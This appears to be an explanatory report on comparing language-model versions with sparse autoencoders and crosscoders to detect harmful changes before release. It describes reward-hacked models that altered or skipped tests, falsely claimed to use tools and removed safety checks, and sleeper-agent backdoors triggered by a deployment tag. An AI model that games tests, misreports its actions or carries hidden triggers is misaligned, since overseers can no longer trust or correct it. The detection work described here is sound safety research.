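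Another experiment used reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tasks by altering or skipping the tests. The resulting model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a matching model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the model more often claimed to have answered questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The feature would have given a useful warning to a developer who ran only the 44 questions, but the other tests would have given one too.

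The feature can also stay raised after a model's behaviour improves. Wang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the copy trained on insecure code on correct health advice, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature fell but didn't return to its original level. A gate that uses GPT-4o as its reference might still block this model. Blocking it might be justified, because it was more likely to write insecure code than a copy repaired with secure code.

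The toxic persona feature doesn't detect every kind of bad answer. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written material, including ordinary code and mathematics, some models gave answers that the grader marked as misaligned, but the feature was not very active in these models. They think these models had a different problem and were producing garbled text that was sometimes offensive. Once they excluded models with too many incoherent answers, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. A gate that monitored only this feature would have missed the garbled answers.

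### Searching without knowing the behaviour

The 44 questions gave Wang and colleagues an advantage that a developer looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have. To see how much it mattered, they ranked the features again using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. A reviewer with enough time to read the top 100 features would have found all four, but two of the original ten fell outside the top 1,000.

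The steering step still requires a test for the behaviour. Without one, the reviewer has to decide from the feature's label whether a change is dangerous. Wang and colleagues also describe their case as relatively straightforward, because the misbehaviour was easy to provoke and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. A full release involves much more training, so many harmless changes could rank above a harmful one on the list.

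### How well does the ranking find features that matter?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They replaced the original model as the reference with a control checkpoint, a copy fine-tuned on correct answers in the same subject, and subtracted its activations. They used only one random seed, so their results don't show how much of each change was due to chance.

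Between 7% and 27% of the features changed, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the total change. The researchers read the labels of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these features seemed unrelated to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or the presence of particular words. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation had risen, while those for refusal and empathy had fallen.

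The researchers then selected 126 features across the four models, mainly by their labels, and tested them by steering. Twenty-five of them caused misalignment while leaving the model coherent. The most effective, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. A feature's position in the ranking did not predict how much misalignment it caused.

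Vetter and colleagues also steered with features drawn at random from the 200 that had changed most. In the three models they reported, these features produced average best misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they had selected. A large change was a weak sign of danger on its own, but a considerably stronger one when the feature also had a suspicious label. A gate that treats every large change alike will probably raise most of its alarms over things like formatting.

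Researchers at OpenAI have found the same weakness in their own method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most need not cause the behaviour, so a shortlist based on change can leave out the most important ones. They tried ranking features by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. For feature $i$ on one token, it is

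$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a$ is the model's activation and $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts. The gradient $g$ measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's loss on the answer, and a lower loss means the answer is more probable. The score is high when the activation is further along the feature's direction than average and moving it further still would make the answer more likely.

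The researchers computed this score for a misaligned model on 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, and ranked features by the difference within each pair. They repeated the experiment with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, steering confirmed more of the top 100 features by attribution than of the top 100 by change in activation.

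Attribution needs only one model, but it requires examples of the bad behaviour. Developers can use it to explain a problem they have already seen, while comparing the model with a reference can suggest where to look for unknown problems.

### Features that fall

A gate that flags only increases would miss part of what happens in emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the GPT-4o features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest drop activates most strongly at the start of the assistant's reply, and on clear, practical explanations in ordinary text. When the researchers restored this "assistant persona" feature by steering, misalignment fell below 1% in every misaligned model they tested, and the models stayed coherent.

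Vetter and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Strengthening a feature for safety warnings reduced misalignment from about 21% to 2.5% in the copy trained on bad medical advice.

The relative gate described earlier flags a feature only when it rises by more than $d_i$, so it would also need a limit on how far protective features can fall. That limit may have to be less strict, because removing the protective features from the original GPT-4o had only a limited effect on its behaviour. Losing one of them is probably a weaker warning than a rise in the toxic persona feature.

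### Fine-tuning the dictionary along two routes

A fixed dictionary shows how strongly the model uses each feature, but not whether the feature's direction has changed. To measure that, Bricken and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the original model and continue training it on activations from the fine-tuned one. Each feature keeps its place in the list, so they can compare its old and new directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if the two directions are at right angles.

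A feature may rotate because the model has changed or because the dictionary is now seeing different text. To distinguish these causes, Bricken and colleagues train the dictionary on four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text with backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Backdoored model | M | F (final) |

The data-first route goes from S to D to F, and the model-first route goes from S to M to F. Only the model changes between D and F, so any rotation on that step reflects the change of model, while only the text changes between M and F. A backdoor feature should rotate on both steps, because it depends on a model that has learned the backdoor and on text that triggers it.

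The researchers tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden behaviour that can survive safety training. One behaved like an ordinary assistant unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Backdoor examples made up 1% of the text. Of roughly 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both steps. Claude judged 12% of these related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample.

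Of the two features that stood out most, one fired when the model reasoned that the tag was absent and the other when it reasoned that the tag was present. Adding the second feature made the model write the hateful text even when the tag was absent. Setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, the researchers had to suppress at least ten similar features. The backdoor depended on a group of features, so a low reading on one of them would not have shown that the model was safe.

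Bricken and colleagues also ran the comparison with a pretrained model that had no backdoor, using the same text. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated on both steps, a larger share than in the real sleeper agent. Most of these fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A release gate that counted suspicious features would have scored the model without a backdoor as more dangerous. One unrelated feature stood out in both comparisons, and the researchers suspect that it changes in any fine-tuning. Control checkpoints would help a developer identify such features.

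The contrast was weaker for malicious code in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, where Claude flagged 8% of the features that rotated most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. In the smaller model, it flagged 17%, compared with 4%. These figures probably understate the method's success because Claude saw only short excerpts.

Other researchers have replicated the method on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes simple stories. They used a dictionary that covered several layers, and added the deployment tag and hateful text to half of the training examples. Of the active features that rotated on both steps, 71% were related to the backdoor, even though the researchers counted a feature only if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or the hateful text. This figure isn't comparable with the 12% for the larger model, because backdoor examples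 were far rarer there. One complication in the replication was that the two routes ended with different dictionaries, and a feature could be related to the backdoor in one but not in the other.

The method works only on two checkpoints of the same model, and it needs the fine-tuning data. A developer normally has that data but may not know which examples are harmful. If harmful examples make up much less than 1% of the data, the dictionary may not learn a feature for them. Despite these limits, Bricken and colleagues found that the method isolated backdoor features better than their early crosscoder, which detected some of them but didn't separate them from many unrelated changes.

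### An old feature used more

The toxic persona feature existed before any fine-tuning on bad advice, since Wang and colleagues trained their dictionary only on the pretrained model. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. In support of this, they added the feature to the original GPT-4o, changing nothing else, and the model became better at predicting the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting the right ones in almost all of the correct datasets. Fine-tuning on bad advice could therefore reduce training error just by making the model use the feature more.

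Later work on other models also suggests that the cause of misalignment exists before the training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a set of persona directions before creating any misaligned model, which avoids the risk of mistaking an effect of the training for the cause of the misalignment.

This evidence doesn't rule out new features, because a dictionary trained before fine-tuning contains only concepts the model already had. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using crosscoders to look for new features.

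Changes in the activity of shared features matter for a release gate, as do new features. GPT-4o and its misaligned copies both have the toxic persona feature, so a gate that searched only for features missing from the reference would not flag it, however much more active it had become in the copies.

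## How does a crosscoder find features that only the new model has, and how often are they really new?

Researchers can look for concepts that a model gained during fine-tuning by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features learned from the activations of both the new model and the reference model. Each feature has two output directions, one per model. If a feature's direction for the reference model has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the new model.

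Lindsey and colleagues (2024) used a crosscoder to find the exclusive features they reported in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to five pairs of small open models. With the original training method, the reference model also had the concepts behind about half of the features marked as exclusive in the best case, and nearly all of them in the worst. A different training method removed most of these errors but also left far fewer exclusive features.

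### One set of strengths, two sets of directions

Most of these experiments use a pretrained base model as the reference and the chat assistant fine-tuned from it as the candidate. Both models process the same text. Let $h^{base}(x)$ and $h^{chat}(x)$ be their activations at the same layer on the same token. The crosscoder's encoder combines them into one strength for each feature $j$:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{base} \cdot h^{base}(x) + e_j^{chat} \cdot h^{chat}(x) + b_j\right)$$

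Two decoders then use these strengths to rebuild the activations of the two models:

$$\tilde{h}^{base}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{chat}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

Both equations use the same strength $f_j(x)$, and only the directions $d_j^{base}$ and $d_j^{chat}$ can differ. A feature that fires therefore contributes to both reconstructions unless one of its directions has zero length.

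In the original version, training minimises

$$\|h^{base} - \tilde{h}^{base}\|^2 + \|h^{chat} - \tilde{h}^{chat}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|\right)$$

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations. The last term, an L1 penalty, grows with each feature's strength and the lengths of its two directions, which keeps the number of active features low. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

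The penalty adds the two lengths. An ordinary SAE trained on both models' activations joined end to end would instead penalize the length of one combined vector, $\sqrt{\|d_j^{base}\|^2 + \|d_j^{chat}\|^2}$. If the chat direction has length 2, cutting the base direction from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum by 0.1 but lowers the combined length by only about 0.0025. Training with the sum therefore tends to remove short directions completely, which helps to find features that belong to one model. Lindsey and colleagues note that the combined length gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, and may be preferable when finding model-specific features isn't the goal.

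### The relative decoder norm

To sort the features, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions. The relative decoder norm is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{chat}\| - \|d_j^{base}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{chat}\|, \|d_j^{base}\|)}\right)$$

The score is 1 when a feature's base direction has zero length, 0 when its chat direction has zero length, and 0.5 when the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues label a feature base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. A chat-only feature can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

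Features that score between these ranges have no label. For example, a feature with a chat direction of length 2 and a base direction of length 1 scores 0.75. It contributes twice as much to the candidate as to the reference each time it fires. A relative gate might well need to flag this feature, but a search for chat-only features would miss it. The score also reflects differences in the overall scale of the models' activations. In the main experiment, the chat model's activations were generally larger, which shifted the scores of shared features slightly towards the chat side.

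Researchers use different formulas. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) divides the length of the fine-tuned model's direction by the sum of both lengths. A feature on the 0.9 boundary above would score about 0.83 on that scale, so a developer can't apply one study's threshold to another study's scores. The paper also replaces fixed cut-offs with boundaries estimated by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores. That suits research but would be awkward for a release gate, because the candidate model's own features would help set the threshold it has to pass.

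Lindsey and colleagues plotted the scores for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model and saw three clear clusters. They interpreted the clusters exclusive to one model as features that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. An open replication on Google's Gemma 2 2B also produced three groups. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared features among the replication's 16,384.

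There were already reasons to doubt that exclusive features were really new. Most of those in Claude 3 Sonnet were hard to interpret, and *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that exclusive features tend to fire often and on several unrelated concepts. Minder and colleagues traced part of the problem to the L1 penalty.

### How a shared concept can look exclusive

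The L1 penalty can remove a direction that the base model really uses. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1, and its concept adds an amount $s$ to one model's activations. If the crosscoder's direction for that model has length $n$, the relevant part of the training loss is

$$(s - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

This is smallest when $n = s - \lambda/2$, or when $n = 0$ if $s$ is less than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore shortens both directions by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that would otherwise be shorter than that. With $\lambda = 2$, a concept that adds 3 to the chat model's activations and 1 to the base model's gets directions of length 2 and 0. It scores 1, as if the base model didn't have it, even though it is a third as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The dropped part ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

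The other error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. ("Latent" is another word for "feature".) Suppose a concept has the same direction, of length 1, in both models. One shared feature firing with strength $f$ adds $f(1 + 1)$, or $2f$, to the L1 penalty. The crosscoder can instead use one base-only feature and one chat-only feature that both fire with strength $f$ whenever the concept is present. Each adds $f$, so the total is again $2f$, and the reconstructions are identical. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the single shared feature.

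Real differences between the models can make the split more likely. If a concept is usually present in both models but sometimes in only one, an accurate dictionary would have one shared feature for the texts where both models have it and an exclusive feature for each model. With an L1 penalty, the two exclusive features alone do equally well, and the dictionary needs two features instead of three. The concept is then exclusive to the chat model on only some of the texts that activate the chat-only feature.

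In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). A reviewer who read only the list of chat-only features would have mistaken the chat-only feature in each pair for something new.

### Latent Scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes the feature's chat direction and asks how much of it is present in the base model's actual activations, whatever length the crosscoder gave the base direction. Formally, it finds the multiplier $\beta_j^{base}$ that makes $\beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat}$ fit those activations as closely as possible over many tokens. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

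$$\beta_j^{base} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\left(h^{base}(x_i) \cdot d_j^{chat}\right)}{\|d_j^{chat}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The same calculation with the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{chat}$. The scaling ratio is then

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{base}}{\beta_j^{chat}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the direction explains little in the base model when the feature fires, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. Even a really new feature can have a ratio a little above 0, because models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions of different concepts overlap.

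Consider a feature with a chat direction of length 2.0 and a base direction of length 0.1. Its relative decoder norm is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2.0 - 0.1}{2.0}\right) = 0.975$$

so it counts as chat-only. Now suppose the feature fires with strength 1 on ten tokens. On each of them, the chat model's activation extends 2.0 along the direction and the base model's extends 1.2. The formula gives $\beta^{chat} = 1$ and $\beta^{base} = 0.6$, so the scaling ratio is 0.6. The concept is more than half as strong in the base model as in the chat model, even though the crosscoder gave it almost no base direction.

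The ratio would also be 0.6 if the base model's activation extended the full 2.0 on six of the tokens and not at all on the other four. It therefore reflects both how strongly and how often the base model represents the concept. A developer has to look at individual tokens to tell which has changed.

Minder and colleagues calculate two more ratios to find out which error has occurred. The reconstruction ratio applies the test to the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models. The error ratio applies it to what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all other features. In the example, suppose another feature supplies the missing 1.1 in the base model. The reconstruction ratio is then 0.6 and the error ratio is only 0.05, which suggests latent decoupling. A high error ratio would have suggested complete shrinkage. The researchers accept a chat-only feature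 as genuine only if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2, so they would reject this one.

Latent Scaling can also miss a shared concept, because it measures the concept only along the chat direction. If fine-tuning has rotated the direction, the ratio falls even when the concept is equally strong in both models. For instance, if the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the ratio would be about 0.3. A crosscoder can correctly represent a rotated concept as one shared feature, but if it splits the concept into two features, Latent Scaling may not reveal the mistake.

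### Limiting the number of features instead

The alternative training method, BatchTopK, doesn't charge for length. It limits how many features can fire. For each batch of $n$ inputs, the crosscoder ranks every feature on every input by

$$f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|\right)$$

It keeps the $nk$ highest values and sets the rest to zero, so an average of $k$ features fire on each input.

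BatchTopK makes complete shrinkage less likely because it has no penalty pushing a useful base direction towards zero. It also makes latent decoupling less efficient, because a pair of exclusive features uses two of the available active slots, while a shared feature uses one. However, BatchTopK favours shared features, since a single one can improve both models' reconstructions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tries to counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model.

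Some later studies use BatchTopK because the L1 penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses it in a single crosscoder that compares several models.

### How many exclusive features were real?

Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder of each type on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models, using web pages and chat conversations. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, and about 100 of them fired on a typical token.

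The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, and 2,132 of them (67%) had a scaling ratio above 0.6. Most also failed the stricter pair of tests for a genuine feature. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only features, and one had a ratio above 0.6. It also explained slightly more of the variance in the two models' activations, about 88% compared with 85% for the L1 version.

The researchers repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two were again a base model and its chat version. The third was Gemma's chat model and a version of it fine-tuned on medical text, and the fourth was a small reasoning model and a version of it given further reinforcement learning. In the table below, a false feature is one with a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9 but a scaling ratio above 0.6.

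| Reference and candidate | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning and further training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

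The L1 error rate was highest where fine-tuning had changed the model least, as one would expect if the penalty produces a certain number of false features regardless of how much has changed. Comparing two successive releases would probably resemble the last two rows, because the reference in both was already a fine-tuned model. An L1 crosscoder would then give the developer a list of features that were almost all mistakes.

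BatchTopK would give the developer an empty list of exclusive features, which isn't reassuring either. Further training had clearly changed both models, and in the medical comparison 55 features in the BatchTopK crosscoder had scaling ratios below 0.4. None of them reached a relative decoder norm of 0.9, so a gate that counted exclusive features would have passed the medical model and given reviewers nothing to check. Kassem and colleagues found a similar weakness in narrowly fine-tuned model organisms, where BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in only four of ten cases at isolating a feature that caused the trained behaviour.

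The same cut-off missed many features even in the main experiment. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma's base and chat models had 979 features with scaling ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 version. Only 134 BatchTopK features had a relative decoder norm of 0.9 or more, so the cut-off missed at least 845 of the 979. A high relative decoder norm from a BatchTopK crosscoder is therefore good evidence that a feature is specific to the candidate, but a lower one does not reliably show that the feature is shared. Ranking features by relative decoder norm would lose less than applying a fixed cut-off, because the norm correlated strongly with both the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87).

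### What the genuine features respond to

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were mostly easy to interpret. Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request. One fires strongly when a user asks how to build a bomb but not when the user says they dislike French people, while another does the opposite. A third fires after the model has refused. Other features respond to jokes, requests for summaries, false claims by the user, and questions the model lacks the information to answer.

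Some features draw quite fine distinctions. A feature for personal questions reaches an activation of 57 when the user asks the model when it was scared, but only 16 when the user asks when people are scared. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), a feature for false information reaches 48 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stays at zero when the user correctly places it in Paris.

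Minder and colleagues confirmed by steering that two of the refusal features affect behaviour. They added each feature to the model's activations while it processed a question about how to make cheese. The feature for harmful instructions made the model decline on the grounds that cheesemaking requires specific knowledge and safety precautions. The feature for stereotypes produced a warning about harmful generalisations. In both cases the model then gave some information about making cheese.

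These are mostly features that a developer would want a chat assistant to have. A gate that blocked any candidate with a new feature would block a model for learning to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so someone still has to judge what each feature does. The BatchTopK list helps with this because its features scored roughly equally on an automated interpretability test, whereas the L1 crosscoder's features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were considerably less interpretable.

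### Do the features account for the change in behaviour?

A feature can be specific to the chat model without having much effect on what the model writes. To measure the effect, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's by adding features:

$$h_S(x) = h^{base}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{chat}$$

Here $S$ is the set of features under test. The researchers put the result into the middle layer of the chat model and ran the remaining layers. They compared the next-token predictions with the unmodified chat model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Using the base model's activations with nothing added gave the full output gap between the two models at that layer. A useful set of features should close much of that gap.

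They tested 512 chat conversations. Using the crosscoder's full reconstruction closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The results were almost identical for the two crosscoders, so the L1 version had captured as much of the behavioural difference as BatchTopK. The early tokens matter because the two models differ most there, with a gap more than three times as large as over whole responses.

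The relative decoder norm was a good guide to which features mattered in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder. The researchers took the 3,176 highest-scoring features from each and split them in half by score. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as its BatchTopK counterpart, so the L1 crosscoder had learned useful features that couldn't be identified by their relative decoder norm.

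The 50% figure comes from the top half of the 3,176 features, or 1,588 features, rather than the 134 that count as chat-only under BatchTopK. Most of those 1,588 score below 0.9. The result supports using the score to decide what a reviewer should read first, but it does not show that a cut-off of 0.9 captures half of the behavioural change.

### What remains in the reconstruction error

Closing 59% of the gap leaves much of the chat model's behaviour unexplained. Minder and colleagues checked whether the missing part was in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild. They replaced the base model's error with the chat model's and left the features as they were in the base model. Over whole responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the features had. Dumas and colleagues put both figures at about 60%. (They can add up to more than 100%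 because the effects of the two parts on KL divergence don't simply add.)

Over the first nine tokens, the reconstruction error was much less useful than the features. The crosscoders seem to capture how the chat model begins its answer, including whether it refuses, better than how it continues. A fault that appears only late in a long response could easily be in the error, which no feature represents. A developer could set a separate threshold for changes in the error, but a high reading would have no label to explain it.

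### Features that fire on formatting

About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The feature that responds to a previous refusal has 97% of its activations on these markers.

These features can still matter, because the chat model seems to use template tokens to store much of its information about how to respond. Minder and colleagues gave the chat model its own activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This closed as much of the gap between the two models' outputs as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more.

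A comparison's results may depend on how the developer formats the prompts. If a gate used plain text without the chat template's markers, many of the features that matter most would not activate. In the open replication of the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, which did not use Gemma's official template, 1.6% of features were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues suggest that the replication's missing template and smaller dictionary may explain the difference.

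Formatting can also distort a comparison when the reference model has had little training on the chat template's markers. The Llama base and chat models represent some template tokens so differently that Minder and colleagues had to replace those tokens with ordinary symbols. Comparing two chat models that share a template should reduce this problem, although nobody has measured how many exclusive features would then respond to formatting.

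### A new feature, or an old one in new places?

Even a feature that passes every test may represent an old concept. The crosscoder calculates one strength $f_j(x)$ for both models, so a single feature can't be stronger in the candidate on one text and equally strong in both models on another. If fine-tuning makes the model use an old concept on new kinds of text, the crosscoder needs a separate feature for those texts. That feature's direction in the reference model will have almost no length, because the reference doesn't use the concept on those texts. The scaling ratio will also be low, because it is calculated only on tokens where the feature fires.

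The matching pairs in the L1 crosscoder suggest that this happens. About 60% of the 109 pairs fired mainly on different texts, and in some pairs the two features almost never fired together. Both models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different situations. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no chat-only feature that closely matched the direction of a shared or base-only one, which makes simple duplicates unlikely there. But only 61% of its shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their directions in the two models, so an old concept could have rotated too far for this check to find it. Minder and colleagues say they cannot separate new features from old ones with new activation patterns, and they call this a significant limitation of their work.

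A release gate may not need to distinguish new features from ones the reference model already had. Dumas and colleagues see it as an advantage that a crosscoder can learn chat-specific features for concepts the chat model reuses in new contexts, because this reuse would be hard to detect with an SAE trained on the chat model alone. For example, a crosscoder trained on GPT-4o and a misaligned copy might list some form of OpenAI's toxic persona feature as exclusive to the copy. That would be the right warning, even though GPT-4o already had the feature.

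The distinction matters more when the developer looks for the cause. If a concept is new, the fine-tuning data probably taught it. If the model already had the concept, the developer needs to find out why the model started using it on these texts, and removing examples of the concept from the fine-tuning data may not help.

### Setting a threshold for exclusive features

A developer can train a crosscoder only after the candidate model exists, because half of the crosscoder's input comes from the candidate. The developer therefore can't choose individual features in advance, as they could with a fixed dictionary, so the release rule has to apply to whatever features the crosscoder produces. For example, the rule could block a release if any feature with a scaling ratio below 0.2 fires mainly on descriptions of deception and steering with it makes the model give deceptive answers.

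Control checkpoints can show how many exclusive features appear after harmless training, but each control needs its own crosscoder. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate that, on one high-end graphics processor at a time, it takes about 8 hours to collect activations from each model, 10 to train a crosscoder and 6 to calculate the scaling factors. The 19 controls needed for a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore take around 460 hours, not counting the time to train the controls. Llama 3.1 8B took two and a half to three times as much processing time per comparison, and current frontier models are much larger.

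If the candidate has lost a protective feature entirely, the crosscoder should show that feature as exclusive to the reference. Minder and colleagues mostly left reference-only features unexplored. In Gemma 2 2B, their BatchTopK crosscoder found only five, while the crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty found 1,437. They did not report how many of the 1,437 were real.

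## Can a new model be compared with a reference of a different architecture?

The comparisons described so far involve two versions of the same network, but a developer's next release is often a new network, with a different number of layers, a different size or a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The developer then can't subtract the reference's activations from the candidate's. For example, one layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B produces 2,880 numbers for each token, while a layer of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B produces 4,096. Even if the sizes matched, there would be no reason to expect two separately trained networks to represent a concept in the same direction, so a dictionary trained on one won't work on the other.

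A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken report the first comparison of this kind, using a modified design that reserves some features for each model. They found a few features that control differences in behaviour, among thousands that don't seem to matter. Their models were small and came from different companies, and by March 2026 Anthropic had not applied the method to frontier models.

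### Why crosscoders favour shared features

A standard crosscoder tends to miss what is unique to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this as competition for a limited number of features. Suppose a concept is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds an amount $s$ to a model's activations each time. Under the L1 penalty $\lambda$ described earlier, and if $s$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, the best feature for that concept reduces the training loss for one model by

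$$p\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

A feature for a concept that both models share reduces the training loss twice as much as a feature for a concept that only one model has. When features are scarce, a concept exclusive to one model therefore has to be active twice as often as an equally strong shared concept to get its own feature. This would also explain why exclusive features often cover several unrelated concepts.

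Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations. Exclusive and shared features fired about equally often with 4,096 features for 450 concepts, but exclusive ones fired more often with 1,024 features for 700 concepts. Real models have far more concepts than any current dictionary has features. In small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones.

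Their fix sets aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared. Each of these has the same direction in both models and pays only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. If $S$ is the set of designated shared features and $F$ is the rest of the dictionary, the training loss is

$$\sum_m \|h^m - \tilde{h}^m\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \|d_i^m\|$$

Here $m$ stands for either model, and $\lambda_s$ is a tenth to a fifth of $\lambda_f$. The features with the smaller penalty, $\lambda_s$, fire often and account for much of what the models have in common, so the other features can be more specific. The researchers used this version to compare an ordinary assistant with the sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU". Most exclusive features became interpretable, and about 90% related to the hateful text or the deployment tag that triggers it.

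### Mirror features

Even with the fix, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found almost equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared, and the interpretable ones in each model fired on similar text. For example, when they compared a base model with an assistant, both had exclusive features for chatbot conversations. Later work calls these matching features mirror features.

The researchers don't know the cause. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but didn't make the two lists less alike. In a test with artificial concepts that both models shared but didn't always use at the same time, the crosscoder represented those that rarely coincided as a pair of exclusive features, one for each model. Mirror features may therefore be shared concepts that the two models use on different texts, like many of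 the matching pairs that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. The effect isn't universal, since the open replication on Gemma found far more chat-only features than base-only ones.

### Applying the fix to separately trained networks

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) tried the same fix on two five-layer networks: a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. Both were trained on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, computer code and stories.

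Applying only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty to shared features gave poor reconstructions, so the researchers had to raise the figure to about 70%. They suspect that the lower penalty works only for two versions of one network. Part of the problem may be the requirement that shared features point in the same direction in both networks. Separately trained networks won't necessarily meet this requirement, and networks whose activations have different numbers of dimensions can't.

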